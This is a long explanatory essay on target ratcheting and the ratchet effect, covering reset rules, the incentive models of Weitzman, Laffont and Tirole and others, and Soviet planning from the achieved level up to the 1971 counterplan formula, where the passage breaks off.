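# Ratchet Effects When Performance Standards Are Reset from Observed Results

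## How standards are reset from past results

A factory has a target of 100 machines for the year and makes 110. Its supervising ministry then sets next year's target at 105. Economists use the term target ratcheting for revising targets in line with past performance. Sales managers revise quotas this way, and regulators revise the terms they offer a utility. AI developers do something similar when they judge the risk of a new model against models already on the market. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance as a partial basis for future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning".

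Each of these cases has an agent, whose results someone judges, and a principal, who sets the level to judge them by. Here the factory is the agent and the ministry is the principal. A standard is any such level, whether people call it a target, a quota, a norm, a limit or a threshold. The reset rule turns past results into the next standard. It may stand in a contract, or it may be no more than a supervisor's habit. A simple form of it is:

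next standard = current standard + planned growth + λ × (result − current standard)

λ (lambda) is the adjustment weight, the share of the gap between result and standard that the principal builds into the next standard. For the factory, planned growth is zero and λ is 0.5, so the new target is 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 105. If the factory had made only 90 machines, the new target would have been 95. If λ were 1, the new target would equal the factory's actual result, 110. If λ were 0, the target would stay at 100 whatever the factory made. It would then be a fixed baseline, a reference level that the principal sets once and does not revise from the agent's later results.

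Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2013), in *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, observe that target setting seldom follows an agreed formula. They used an equation of this kind, with a further term for shortfalls, to study 376 branches of a travel retailer between 2002 and 2006. Researchers in such a study estimate λ by comparing recorded targets with recorded results. The estimate describes how supervisors behaved on average, whether or not any of them had a number in mind.

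CCU, the largest producer and distributor of beverages in Chile, has a written rule for setting sales goals. Before 2014, supervisors in its central sales division set goals as they saw fit. Since then, the division has calculated each salesperson's monthly goal for each type of product from past sales alone. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, give the formula: 25% of last month's sales, 15% of sales the month before, 10% of sales the month before that, and 50% of sales in the same month a year earlier. If a salesperson sells 100 cases every month except for one month of 120, the next three goals are 105, 103 and 102, and the goal for the same month a year later is 110. Those four increases add up to 20 cases, the extra amount sold. Roughly half of a CCU salesperson's pay depends on the ratio of sales to goal, so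 a higher goal means less pay for the same sales.

### Why principals use past results

The ministry revises the target instead of leaving it at 100 for good because the factory's managers know more than the ministry does about what the factory can make. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, start their analysis of central planning from this gap in knowledge. The planner cannot observe the workforce's ability or the plant's true capacity, but it can observe output, which is evidence of both. Similar gaps exist between a company and its divisions and between a tax authority and a taxpayer, and Freixas and colleagues expected their reasoning to apply to such cases too.

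Past results also cost little to collect. Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of External Performance Expectations in the Target Setting*, borrow from the economist Kevin Murphy an account in which firms weigh information by the cost of collecting it, its power to predict future performance, and the extent to which managers can influence it. Last year's output is already in the accounts and is usually a fair guide to next year's, but the manager whose target depends on it also produces it. Business plans and budgets contain more information about the future, but managers write those as well. Kwon and colleagues cite a US retail firm that introduced a bonus plan and let store managers help set their own goals. The managers set lower goals and then tended just to meet them.

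A principal can avoid this weakness with an external anchor, a reference that the agent's own results affect little or not at all. The anchor can be a peer group's performance, an independent test or a fixed baseline. However, Kwon and colleagues note that data on competitors are limited and that choosing a peer group requires judgement.

A fixed baseline requires no comparison with peers, but it can be wrong from the start. When a firm installs new equipment, neither the firm nor its workers know at first what a reasonable rate of work is. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2013) takes this example from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Timing the work with a stopwatch reduces the uncertainty, but less so when workers improve with experience. Suppose the firm guesses 100 pieces a day and pays a bonus above that level. If the machine allows 130, the firm pays the bonus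 for ordinary work for as long as the machine runs. If it allows only 80, nobody ever earns the bonus. A baseline that was right in its first year can also become outdated when a better machine arrives or demand falls. Bhaskar therefore regards later adjustment as efficient, but notes that expecting it weakens the incentive to work hard today.

The share of the gap that should be added to the next target depends on why the gap arose. A surplus of 10 machines may come from a lasting improvement, such as a better production line, or from a one-time event, such as a single large order. According to Aranda and colleagues, a supervisor with perfect information would add all of the lasting part to the target and none of the temporary part. Real supervisors seldom know which is which, so a λ between 0 and 1 is a compromise.

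Another reason to keep λ low is that the agent benefits from a lasting improvement for longer. Suppose a factory's output rises permanently by 10 and its target starts equal to the old output. With λ at 1, the factory beats its target by 10 in the first year and never again. With λ at 0.5, it beats the target by 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. The total is always the improvement divided by λ, so with λ at 0.25 it is 40. If beating the target earns a bonus, a lower λ therefore makes a lasting improvement worth more to the people who make it.

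### When resetting is neutral

The reset rule by itself can lower targets as well as raise them, although the word "ratchet" suggests a mechanism that turns only one way. Suppose that the factory can make 110 machines every year, planned growth is zero, λ is 0.5, and the ministry treats surpluses and shortfalls alike. A starting target of 100 then rises to 105, 107.5, 108.75 and so on towards 110, while a starting target of 130 falls to 120, 115, 112.5 and so on towards the same figure. Each reset multiplies the gap between target and output by (1 − λ), here one half, so the gap converges to zero for any λ above 0 and up to 1.

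Variation in output does not by itself create a trend in the standard. Over many years, the rule makes the standard a weighted average of past results. With the adjustment weight λ at 0.5, the last result counts for 50%, the one before it for 25%, the one before that for 12.5%, and so on. The rule treats good and bad years the same way, so the standard moves up and down around average output. If luck in one year is independent of luck in the next, the variance of the standard settles at λ/(2 − λ) times the variance of output. For output that varies around 110 with a standard deviation of 10, the target would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 with λ at 0.5, and about 2.3 with λ at 0.1. A lower λ makes the standard steadier but slower to catch up with a real change in output.

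Suppose the ministry also adds 2 machines a year to the target for planned growth. If the factory's capacity grows by 2 a year, the target keeps pace. If capacity stays at 110, the target rises until the yearly addition equals the yearly correction, which happens when the target exceeds actual output by planned growth divided by λ. With λ at 0.5, the target settles at 114 and the factory misses it by 4 every year. With λ at 0.1, it settles at 130. Principals who add growth on schedule and give little weight to results can therefore set targets far above what the agent can do.

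One-way drift is the cumulative movement of a standard in one direction, stricter or looser, over several resets. The climb from 100 to 110 corrects a poor starting point and stops when the correction is complete, though it looks like drift until then. A standard moves past average output, or settles below what the agent can do, only if there is another cause.

### What pushes a standard away from average ability

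The arithmetic above takes the factory's output as given, but its managers may anticipate the reset. If they know that making 110 machines this year will raise next year's target, they have to weigh the reward for better results now against harder targets later, the trade-off Weitzman analysed. They may decide to make only 102. If they do so every year, the target settles at 102. The rule still averages past output, but the managers now limit that output strategically, so the standard ends up below what the factory could achieve.

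Raising standards after good results without lowering them after bad ones can push the other way, making standards stricter even when performance has not improved. Suppose a factory's output alternates between 120 and 100, and the ministry raises the target by half of every surplus but never lowers it after a shortfall. A target of 110 rises to 115 after the first good year, stays there through the bad year, rises to 117.5 after the next good year, and gradually approaches 120, the factory's best result. If the ministry also cut the target by half of every shortfall, the target would hover around the average output of 110.

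In safety and quality work, standards often start to slip because of a tolerance, the shortfall from the reference that the principal still accepts. If a buyer accepts any batch of material up to 5% weaker than the last accepted batch, and the supplier uses the whole allowance each time, strength falls from 100 to 95, then 90.25, then about 85.7, and the tenth batch is just under 60. This is chained comparison, in which the principal judges each new item against the last accepted one instead of a constant reference. If the buyer had compared every batch with the original 100, the same 5% tolerance would have kept accepted batches at 95 or above. Accumulated tolerances loosen the standard with no natural stopping point above zero, because the results fall with the standard.

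These pressures can occur together and make each other harder to detect. If the ministry never cuts a target, a single good year raises the target permanently, so managers have more reason to avoid one. The target may then stay flat for years. It would also stay flat if the reset were neutral and the factory were working at its steady capacity, so telling the two cases apart requires other evidence, such as what agents do when the principal changes the rule.

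### Target ratcheting and the ratchet effect

Target ratcheting occurs when the principal resets a standard from past results, and the ratchet effect is the agent's response of holding back output because better results now would raise the standard later. Kwon and colleagues and Aranda and colleagues both make this distinction, and Freixas and colleagues also reserved "ratchet effect" for the underproduction that revision causes. Either can occur without much of the other. A ministry may revise targets every year while managers work at full capacity because they expect to move to another post or do not understand the rule. Managers may also hold back because they fear a revision the ministry never intended.

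In *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm*, Brahm and Poblete draw a related distinction between the direct and strategic effects of an incentive on the agent. The direct effect is the worker's response to the current reward, weighed against the effort required. The strategic effect is the worker's response to how today's result might lead the principal to change the scheme later. Only the strategic effect depends on the reset rule. The principal can weaken it by making a commitment, a promise the agent believes, not to use past results in some stated way. Freixas and colleagues thought that planners in practice mostly make no such promise, and built their model on that assumption.

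Other sources use these terms less consistently. Bain, Miller and colleagues call the target-setting practice "the ratchet" in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, just as Weitzman called it the "ratchet principle". In the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the economics of regulation, "ratchet effect" means the tightening that a producer foresees in its next contract if the authority sees high profits.

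Writers also disagree about whether ratcheting includes downward revision. LSE Accounting's *Target Ratcheting*, a research brief by Wim Van der Stede, uses the term for targets that rise after good results and do not fall after bad ones. Aranda and colleagues deliberately define it more broadly, to cover both upward and downward revision. The broader definition has the advantage of leaving open whether a given principal treats the two alike, which is an empirical question.

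Outside the study of incentives, "ratchet effect" usually refers to anything that advances and does not go back. In public finance, it describes government spending that rises in a war or an economic crisis and does not return to its earlier level, a pattern that Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman in 1961 traced in British public expenditure. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has used it for the way human cultures build on earlier inventions without losing them. The ratchet effect in incentives does not require this one-way movement. A target that moves down as readily as up can still give managers a reason to hold back, if a better result this year makes next year's target higher than it would otherwise have been.

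## Why agents hold back output when targets follow performance

Managers who make 102 machines when they could make 110 may be acting sensibly, because higher output raises this year's bonus but also later targets. Weitzman modeled this trade-off as a choice over many periods, with uncertain results and an explicit rule for resetting targets. He showed that the effect on incentives can be explained in simple economic terms.

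### How much of the bonus remains

Suppose the ministry pays the factory a bonus b for every machine above the target and deducts b for every machine below it. The factory knows the adjustment weight λ, discounts future money at an annual interest rate r, and expects the arrangement to continue indefinitely. If it makes one extra machine this year and changes nothing else, it earns b now, but next year's target is higher by λ. Output returns to normal next year, so it falls short of the raised target by an additional λ, and the ministry then reverses part of the target increase. The target is therefore higher by λ(1 − λ) in the second year, by λ(1 − λ)² in the third, and so on.

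Each extra machine in a target costs the factory b in the year it applies. The present value of all these costs is:

b × [λ/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + λ(1 − λ)²/(1 + r)³ + …] = b × λ/(r + λ)

The sum is simple because each term is the one before it multiplied by (1 − λ)/(1 + r). Subtracting it from the bonus leaves:

net reward for one extra machine = b × r/(r + λ)

With a bonus of 10, r at 0.1 and λ at 0.4, the extra machine raises the next three targets by 0.4, 0.24 and 0.144. These increases cost the factory 4, 2.4 and 1.44, or 3.64, 1.98 and 1.08 in present value. The present value of all future costs is 8, so the factory keeps 2, a fifth of the stated bonus.

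The increases in the target add up to one machine. The factory therefore eventually pays back the whole bonus and gains only from the delay, as if the ministry had given it an interest-free loan. If r were zero, the factory would gain nothing. It gains more from a lower λ, which spreads the repayment over more years.

| Interest rate per period | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% of the bonus remains | 11% | 5% |
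| 10% | 50% | 20% | 9% |
| 25% | 71% | 38% | 20% |

The interest rate here is the rate for one review period, so more frequent reviews make the problem worse. An annual rate of 10% is about 0.8% a month. If the ministry reset the target every month with λ still at 0.4, only about 2% of the bonus would remain.

Suppose the managers would need 1 in compensation for the effort of making the first machine above 100, 2 for the second, 3 for the third, and so on. With a fixed target and a bonus of 10 per extra machine, they make 110 machines. When the reset rule reduces the net reward to 2, they stop at 102. An extra machine is worth 2 to them whether the target is 90 or 130, so a ministry that responds to low output by raising the target will not get more machines.

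The ministry could get the managers to make 110 machines again by raising the bonus to 50 per machine, since a fifth of that is 10. But every accident would then cost the managers five times as much in the year it happened, which matters if they dislike risk.

Freixas and colleagues objected that this kind of analysis takes the reset rule as given and assumes the planner has committed to it in advance. A ministry that learns from one year's output that the factory can make 110 machines has no obvious reason to move the target only 40% of the way there. The later theory therefore starts with a principal that lacks information and is free to use whatever it learns.

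### Why an able agent imitates a less able one

Suppose a worker produces 100 units a year for ordinary pay, which is just enough to keep a less able person in the job. An able worker can produce the same 100 units with less effort, a saving worth 10 in money. Management cannot tell which kind of worker it has. It offers a bonus of 25 for another 20 units, which would take the able worker extra effort worth 10.

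Making the extra units gains the worker 15 this year. It also shows management what the worker can do, so from next year management requires 120 units for ordinary pay. The worker then puts in an extra 10 of effort every year without compensation. This eliminates the worker's previous surplus of 10, so the job is now only just worth keeping.

Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. The later losses are worth 10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ + … = 10δ/(1 − δ). The worker gains by revealing the ability only if this sum is less than 15, which requires δ below 0.6. A discount factor of 0.6 corresponds to an interest rate of 67% per period. At an interest rate of 10%, the later losses are worth 100, and the worker does better by continuing to make 100 units like everyone else.

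Management could offer more than 110 for the 20 extra units, although they cost the worker only 10. However, a bonus that large would also attract less able workers. If the extra units cost a less able worker 60, that worker could produce them once, collect the bonus, and leave before the new requirement took effect. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025) calls this the "take-the-money-and-run" strategy. It limits a principal's ability to buy information with one large payment.

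Economists have disagreed about whether strong incentives are enough to overcome the ratchet effect. According to Bhaskar, Edward Lazear argued in 1986 that they are, with no loss of efficiency, if workers are indifferent to risk. Robert Gibbons replied the same year that the argument implicitly assumed a long-term commitment by the firm. He showed that without one, the firm cannot get the efficient amount of effort from its more productive workers.

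In the worked example, management's later demand for 120 units is an assumption. Freixas and colleagues derive such demands from the planner's own interests. In their model, a firm has either high or low productivity, and only the firm knows which. The planner announces a quota and a bonus per unit above it, observes the firm's output, and updates its estimate of the firm's productivity. It then chooses the quota and bonus that suit it best for the second and final period. Transferring money to firms has a social cost, so the planner leaves them as little surplus as it can. If it knows that a firm is highly productive, it sets terms that leave the firm no surplus. If it is still unsure, it has to offer terms that a less productive firm would accept, and a highly productive firm makes a profit on those terms.

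The highly productive firm has two sensible choices in the first period. It can produce the amount that is most profitable under the current bonus, or it can produce exactly what a less productive firm would. Any other amount would reveal its high productivity and earn less than the first choice. So it compares the profit it loses now by imitating the less productive firm with the discounted surplus it keeps later. It imitates if the loss is smaller than the surplus, and otherwise reveals its productivity.

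In the range between these cases, a highly productive firm randomises between revealing its productivity and imitating a less productive firm, because the value of imitation depends on what the planner expects. If highly productive firms usually reveal themselves, low output is convincing evidence of low productivity. The planner then offers generous terms to any firm with low output, which makes imitation more tempting. The firm randomises only when imitation is exactly as valuable to it as revealing its productivity.

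A higher bonus in the first period can discourage the better firm from imitating the weaker one, since it gives up more by holding back output. Freixas and colleagues consider a case where production costs rise with the square of output. If δ is 0.9 and the better firm is twice as productive as the other, it is certain to reveal itself only if the bonus is at least 1.3 times the shadow price of output, which is the value of a unit to society after allowing for the cost of raising the money to pay for it. If the better firm is only 10% more productive, the bonus has to be about 3.1 times the shadow price. Small differences in ability therefore require the largest bonuses to uncover and are the least useful to know about, so the planner may do best to leave them hidden.

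When a higher bonus makes it more costly for a productive firm to imitate a less productive one, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as the one the planner would set in a single-period relationship. The planner may pay more than that single-period bonus to learn what the firm can do, so the ratchet effect can appear as high early bonuses as well as low output. In the model, the planner may also offer first-period terms so harsh that a less productive firm does not operate at all, which makes it harder for the better firm to pass as one.

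Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, reached a stronger conclusion by allowing a continuous range of abilities instead of just two. In their model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees the project's cost but not the firm's efficiency or how hard its manager works to reduce costs. Laffont and Tirole proved that no first-period payment scheme can get every firm to reveal its efficiency.

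The proof relies on the fact that a small deception can be profitable even when a large one is not. If a firm is already doing what is best for it in the first period, a slight change loses it very little, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the change. The gain in the second period grows roughly in proportion to the change. Suppose that pretending to be 20 units less efficient lowers a firm's profit by 20 now and raises it by 18 later, which makes the deception unprofitable. Pretending to be 10 units less efficient then loses 5 and gains 9, and pretending to be 1 unit less efficient loses 0.05 and gains 0.9. A high enough bonus can make imitation unprofitable when there are only two widely separated abilities, but when abilities form a continuous range, there is always a slightly less efficient firm to imitate.

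Laffont and Tirole also showed that when the range of abilities is small, the regulator can do no better than a first-period scheme under which many different firms behave alike. This holds even when the best single-period scheme would separate them completely. They report an anecdote from the accounting scholar Joel Demski about garment workers at Levi's who hid finished inventory to avoid looking too productive. According to Bhaskar, James Malcomson extended the result in 2013 to informal long-term relationships in which the principal does not hold all the bargaining power.

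### Short relationships and competing employers

An agent who will soon leave has less to lose from a higher target. In the Weitzman setting, a manager in the last year of a posting keeps the whole bonus, because a successor faces the higher targets. With r at 0.1 and λ at 0.4, a manager with one further year to serve keeps 64% of the bonus, one with two further years 44%, and one with five further years 24%. The able worker in the example would reveal the extra 20 units if one year remained after this one, since the later loss would be worth about 9, but not if two years remained, since the loss would be worth about 17.

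A chance of leaving the job has the same effect as a higher interest rate. At an interest rate of 10%, the able worker would reveal the extra units if the chance of leaving at the end of each year were above 34%. A ministry could use this effect by moving managers between factories. But a transfer helps only if the ministry has learned about the factory, because if output revealed the manager's own talent, the ministry can use that knowledge to set the manager's next target.

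At the other extreme, Ekmekci and colleagues cite 2020 work by Dino Gerardi and Lucas Maestri on an open-ended relationship between one principal and one agent. If both are very patient and the less able type is not too rare, the agent never reveals anything.

Management in the example can require 120 units for ordinary pay only because the able worker has no better job available. If a rival employer could see that the worker produces 120 units and offered to pay 10 more, management would have to match the offer or lose the worker. Ekmekci and colleagues credit Yoshitsugu Kanemoto and Bentley MacLeod with showing in 1992 that competition for experienced workers can solve the employer's commitment problem in this way. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found in theory and in experiments that competition nearly eliminates the effect, whether market conditions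 favour firms or workers.

Competition can even reverse the incentive to hold back output. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) models a labour market in which performance reveals people's abilities and each period's wage depends on the output employers expect. Good results today raise future wages, so people have a reason to work hard without any explicit bonus. Laffont and Tirole observed that Holmstrom's agent tries to prove he is efficient, while theirs may try to prove he is inefficient. They noted that Holmstrom's model differs from theirs in having competition, an agent who does not know his own ability at the start, and no contracts that tie pay to output.

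Rival employers protect a worker from the ratchet effect only if they can observe the worker's results and those results show something useful to them. A salesperson can take a strong record to another company, but a worker whose high output comes from an unusually easy machine would have to leave the machine behind.

### When neither side knows how hard the job is

Bhaskar built his model around new equipment of this kind. The job is either easy or hard, and the firm and the worker both learn which from the results. The firm cannot observe effort, so when a worker slacks, only the worker knows why the result was poor.

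The following numbers illustrate one of the small examples in Bhaskar. A worker who makes an effort succeeds 90% of the time if the job is easy and 50% of the time if it is hard. Without effort, the rates are 50% and 10%. The worker and the firm both start out thinking the job is equally likely to be easy or hard. If the firm believes the worker made an effort, it puts the chance of an easy job at 64% after a success and 17% after a failure. A worker who in fact made no effort puts that chance higher than the firm does in both cases, at 83% after a success and 36% after a failure.

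The firm then sets the next period's pay so that the job is just acceptable to someone who shares its overly pessimistic view. The worker knows the job is probably easier than the firm thinks, and so expects a surplus. With other numbers, slacking can leave the worker more pessimistic than the firm after some results, and the firm's next offer is then too low. But the worker can turn that offer down and be no worse off than after working properly, because the firm would have left no surplus in that case either. Slacking can therefore raise the worker's future surplus but cannot lower it.

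Paying more for good results today does not solve the problem, because a reward large enough to prevent slacking also encourages overwork. Suppose that, at the effort the firm wants, a little more effort costs the worker 10, while a little less saves 10 and brings an expected 3 in future surplus. To prevent slacking, the firm has to make that bit of effort worth at least 13 today, but at 13 the worker gains by working harder than the firm intended. Overwork makes the firm think the job is easier than it is, so its next offer will be too low, but the worker can refuse it. Bhaskar proved that, in the first period, the firm cannot get the worker to choose any level of effort between the minimum and the maximum.

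A ratchet effect can thus arise without hidden ability. The worker in this model has no private information when the relationship begins, and economists usually expect a contract signed at that stage to avoid most of the trouble that private information causes. The contract does not do so here because neither side can bind itself for the second period.

The result depends on the assumption that the worker faces an all-or-nothing choice between staying and quitting, with no surplus from staying. Intermediate levels of effort become possible again if the worker's outside opportunities are uncertain and private, so that a slightly worse offer makes quitting only slightly more likely. They also become possible if a pay floor always leaves the worker a surplus. With such a floor, the prospect of the second period can even make the worker try harder in the first.

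Bhaskar and George Mailath analysed a similar model in which the worker either makes an effort or does not. They found that the difficulty of motivating effort grows at least in proportion to the length of the relationship, so asking for high effort throughout eventually becomes unprofitable. In the Weitzman setting, by contrast, the share of the bonus lost to higher targets never exceeds λ/(r + λ), however long the relationship lasts.

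### Promises not to use what results reveal

In the example of the able worker, suppose the extra 20 units are worth 30 to the company. If it paid the bonus of 25 every year, it would gain 5 a year and the worker would gain 15, so both would be better off than when the worker hides the ability to produce more. But once the worker has made 120 units, the company can get the extra units without paying the bonus and gain 30 a year. The worker foresees this and does not believe a promise to keep paying the bonus.

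Laffont and Tirole found that if their regulator could commit for both periods, it would offer the same scheme twice. In the second period it would know how efficient the firm is but choose not to use that knowledge. The firm would then have no reason to hide its efficiency, and the ratchet effect would disappear. The regulator would give up some of what it could have taken from the firm in the second period, but would gain more from the firm's better behaviour in the first.

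The content of the principal's promise matters as much as whether the principal keeps it. The ministry in the Weitzman setting follows its rule every year, and the factory still loses four-fifths of the bonus. Only a promise to give past results less weight, or none, would restore the incentive. But giving them no weight is not always best. Freixas and colleagues cite a finding by Holmstrom that the revision procedures in a Soviet incentive scheme generally did better than fixed targets.

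Laffont and Tirole gave several reasons why principals often cannot promise not to use what an agent's performance reveals. A government cannot bind its successors. Contracts are costly to write, and nobody can describe in advance a task or technology that does not exist yet, so organisations leave decisions to someone's discretion, and that person can use whatever the agent has revealed. A principal that expects to be replaced also cares less about the future than the agent does, so it is less willing to pay for information now, and the agent is more likely to conceal it.

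A commitment can also fail because both sides later want to change it, for instance when the job proves far easier or harder than the contract assumed. Bhaskar points out that in some settings the principal must therefore commit both to the second-period contract and to refusing any renegotiation. In the new-equipment model, the worker must also commit, because the option of quitting helps undermine the incentives.

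Laffont and Tirole describe a model by David Baron and David Besanko in which the regulator can still revise its terms but must treat the firm "fairly", and the firm in return commits to stay. This partial commitment allows firms to reveal in the first period how efficient they are, which is impossible in Laffont and Tirole's own model.

### When other agents are watching

Many principals deal with a large number of agents, and agents who have not yet revealed their ability may watch how the principal treats those who have. Suppose a company has 100 able workers and has promised a bonus of 25 each for the coming year to the ten who have revealed their ability. Breaking the promise would save it 250. But if the other 90 see this and never make more than 100 units, the company loses everything it would have earned from their extra output. Once all 100 workers have revealed their ability, the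 company no longer has this reason to keep its promises.

Ekmekci and colleagues build a model on this reasoning. Agents have either low or high production costs, and the principal can commit only to the current period's contract. If the principal breaks a promise to any agent, all the others see it and stop revealing their costs. This threat works only while some agents have not yet revealed their costs. Low-cost agents therefore reveal themselves gradually, a different group in each period, and eventually all of them do.

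An agent who reveals that its costs are low goes through two phases. In the first, the principal asks for more output than is efficient and pays as if the agent's costs were high, which leaves the agent a surplus. Output and payment then decline over several periods. In the second phase, the principal pays only the agent's true cost and keeps the whole surplus. The principal would prefer to pay the entire reward at once, to avoid relying on a promise of later payment, but has to spread the payments out because a high-cost agent could otherwise take the money and leave.

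In a career, this would mean that pay and workload rise sharply when a worker's ability becomes known, then slowly decline. Ekmekci and colleagues find examples that seem consistent with this pattern in IT consulting and entertainment, where skills are specific to projects and firms often renegotiate contracts, but these examples do not test the model.

Ekmekci and colleagues show that even with many agents and patient parties, agents reveal their costs only if the principal gains more from future revelations than it loses by keeping its existing promises. That loss includes the surplus it owes to agents in the first phase and the inefficiency of asking them for too much output. If the condition fails, no agent ever reveals its costs, and all of them produce the same modest quantity. Agents must also find out when the principal breaks a promise to another agent. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest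 that a retailer such as Walmart, with thousands of suppliers, could use these links between relationships to learn their true costs. If it could break a promise to one supplier without the others finding out, they would have no reason to trust it.

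## Planning from the achieved level in the Soviet economy

A Soviet enterprise could not leave its ministry for another that offered better terms, so it lacked the protection that an able worker can get from competition between employers. From about 1930, central planners decided what enterprises should produce, allocated their materials and fixed their prices. Each enterprise drew up an annual plan that divided production into quarters and months. Its superiors approved or changed the plan, then allocated supplies and money to match.

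The ministry usually set the new target by adding an increment for growth to last year's output. Soviet planners called this planning "from the achieved level". Igor Birman, an economist who had run the planning departments of two Soviet factories before he moved to the United States, used the phrase as the title of a 1978 article. In its pure form, the practice is the reset rule with an adjustment weight λ of 1.

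If the ministry had paid managers for whatever they produced, there would have been no target to raise. Weitzman (1976) explains in *The new Soviet incentive model* that planners could not do this because one factory's output was another's input, so they had to know in advance roughly who would produce what. Too little of an intermediate good could be a disaster, and an unexpected surplus was nearly worthless.

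### Why managers avoided large surpluses

Managers received bonuses, sometimes as large as their base salaries, for meeting the plan. A manager who missed the target lost the bonus, so managers needed targets their factories could reach each year.

Suppose a factory can make 110 machines this year and its capacity grows by 3% a year. Its first target is 100, and the ministry sets every later target 5% above the previous year's output. One manager always makes as many machines as possible. Another makes exactly the planned number for as long as the factory can.

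| Year | Capacity | Target for the manager who makes all he can | Target for the manager who only meets the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 113.3 | 115.5 | 105.0 |
| 3 | 116.7 | 119.0 | 110.3 |
| 4 | 120.2 | 122.5 | 115.8 |
| 5 | 123.8 | 126.2 | 121.6 |
| 6 | 127.5 | 130.0 | 127.6 |

The first manager earns a bonus in year 1 and then misses every target. The second earns a bonus in each of the first five years and narrowly misses the target in the sixth, when the hidden capacity runs out. A manager who aimed to beat each target by 1% would earn four bonuses. A small surplus gave some protection against a breakdown late in the year and raised the next target only slightly.

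Weitzman notes that when a target was too high to reach, the ratchet could also lead an enterprise to miss it badly on purpose. In year 2, the first manager cannot reach 115.5 and will get no bonus whether the factory makes 113 machines or 100. Making 100 instead of 113 would lower the year 3 target from 119 to 105, which the factory could easily meet.

### What émigrés reported

The best-known description of how managers behaved comes from Joseph Berliner, an economist in Harvard's project on the Soviet social system. For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), he spent seven months among former Soviet citizens who were displaced persons in Germany. They described how industrial managers of the 1930s and 1940s hoarded plant capacity, labour and materials, preferred products that were easy to make over those that customers needed, and rushed production at the end of each plan period to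 reach the quota. Managers relied on agents with personal connections, known as *tolkachi* or "pushers", to get supplies.

The ratchet does not explain all of this behaviour. Supplies were chronically short, so managers would have kept spare labour and materials even if targets had never followed output. Any bonus that depends on reaching a quota by a deadline can be expected to produce an end-of-period rush. The ratchet better explains why managers concealed capacity, but concealed capacity also helped factories cope with late deliveries, so managers could have had both motives.

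The interviewees had left the Soviet Union and not gone back, so they were not a random sample of its managers, and many had cause to dislike the system. They were also recalling events from years earlier, for a project funded by the US Air Force. Berliner used published Soviet materials alongside the interviews, which allowed some checking. Such interviews can establish that a practice existed and how managers explained it, but they are a poor guide to how common it was or how much it reduced output.

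Birman had also seen planning from the planners' side, since he had worked on plans for whole industries. His article relied on his own experience and cited no Soviet literature, so it has some of the same limits. Soviet officials had no interest in confirming what émigrés said, but they supported part of the account when they argued for the economic reform of 1965. They acknowledged that the existing system did not motivate enterprises to reach high rates of production.

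To measure how closely targets followed output, a researcher would need records from many enterprises over several years, including any changes that ministries made to targets during the year. A good test would compare two factories with the same capacity, one of which had lost a month's production to a fire. The factory that had the fire would get a lower target for the next year if the ministry planned from the achieved level, but the same target as the other factory if the ministry knew their capacity. A simple correlation between output and targets would not distinguish these cases, because a ministry that knew each factory's capacity would also set higher targets for factories with higher output.

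Direct evidence of agents holding back is also thin. Charness and colleagues wrote in a 2008 version of their paper that almost all the empirical evidence of ratchet effects they knew of came from experiments, apart from early ethnographic studies of workplaces. The other exception was a study of farm leases by Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck, which found limited evidence of the effect.

Political pressure also raised Soviet targets, so a high target is not in itself a sign of ratcheting. *The Disappearance of Planning in the Plan* repeats a remark by Stanislav Strumilin, an economist at the state planning agency, Gosplan, who said that his planners finally preferred to "stand" for higher growth rates than to "sit" in prison for lower ones. Strumilin lost his post at Gosplan in 1930. Targets set under such pressure could far exceed anything an enterprise had achieved.

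### The stable norms of 1965

Premier Alexei Kosygin's 1965 reform drew on proposals by the economist Evsei Liberman. It cut each enterprise's targets from 30 to 9 and made sales and profitability the main measures of success. Enterprises could pay part of their profits into three funds, one for bonuses, one for housing and social facilities, and one for development. Norms determined how much went into each fund, and the reformers intended to keep these norms fixed for several years.

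A stable norm lets an enterprise keep the benefit of an improvement. Suppose the norm puts 5% of profit into the bonus fund. If profit rises from 1,000 to 1,200, the fund rises from 50 to 60 and stays there as long as the higher profit lasts. But if the ministry reacts to the larger fund by cutting the norm to about 4.2%, the fund falls back to 50. The enterprise then has to earn 1,200 for the bonus it used to get for 1,000, just as if the ministry had raised its target.

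According to Weitzman, Soviet authorities had sometimes adjusted incentive schemes to reduce differences between enterprises' bonus funds. He warned that doing this systematically would defeat the purpose of the schemes. A ministry might consider the adjustment fair, since a large fund could reflect good luck or generous prices, but managers whose funds had grown through better work would also lose part of them.

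The reform also depended on enterprises and agencies that had not yet changed. *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, a contemporary account, notes that most enterprises were still under the old system in 1966 and that the organisations that distributed materials worked as before. An enterprise with more freedom to plan its production still could not get a machine if the supply organisation failed to deliver it. *Problems of Raising Efficiency* forecasts that the reform would take four or five years to have its full effect. The Soviet leadership began to curtail the reform after the Prague Spring of 1968, so the norms never had a long trial under the conditions their designers intended.

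### The counterplan formula

The next reform was meant to make managers reveal what their factories could do. It built on the counterplan, in which an enterprise's workers proposed to exceed the state plan. Workers at a Leningrad factory had pioneered the practice in 1930. From 1971, ministries began to make the size of an enterprise's bonus fund depend on how ambitious its own proposal was, and participation was compulsory.

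Weitzman describes three stages. The ministry first announces a tentative target, a tentative bonus fund and three coefficients, α, β and γ. The enterprise then proposes its own target, higher or lower than the tentative one, which changes the planned fund:

planned fund = tentative fund + β × (proposal − tentative target)

At the end of the year, the ministry compares output with the proposal:

if output is above the proposal: final fund = planned fund + α × (output − proposal)

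if output is below the proposal: final fund = planned fund − γ × (proposal − output)

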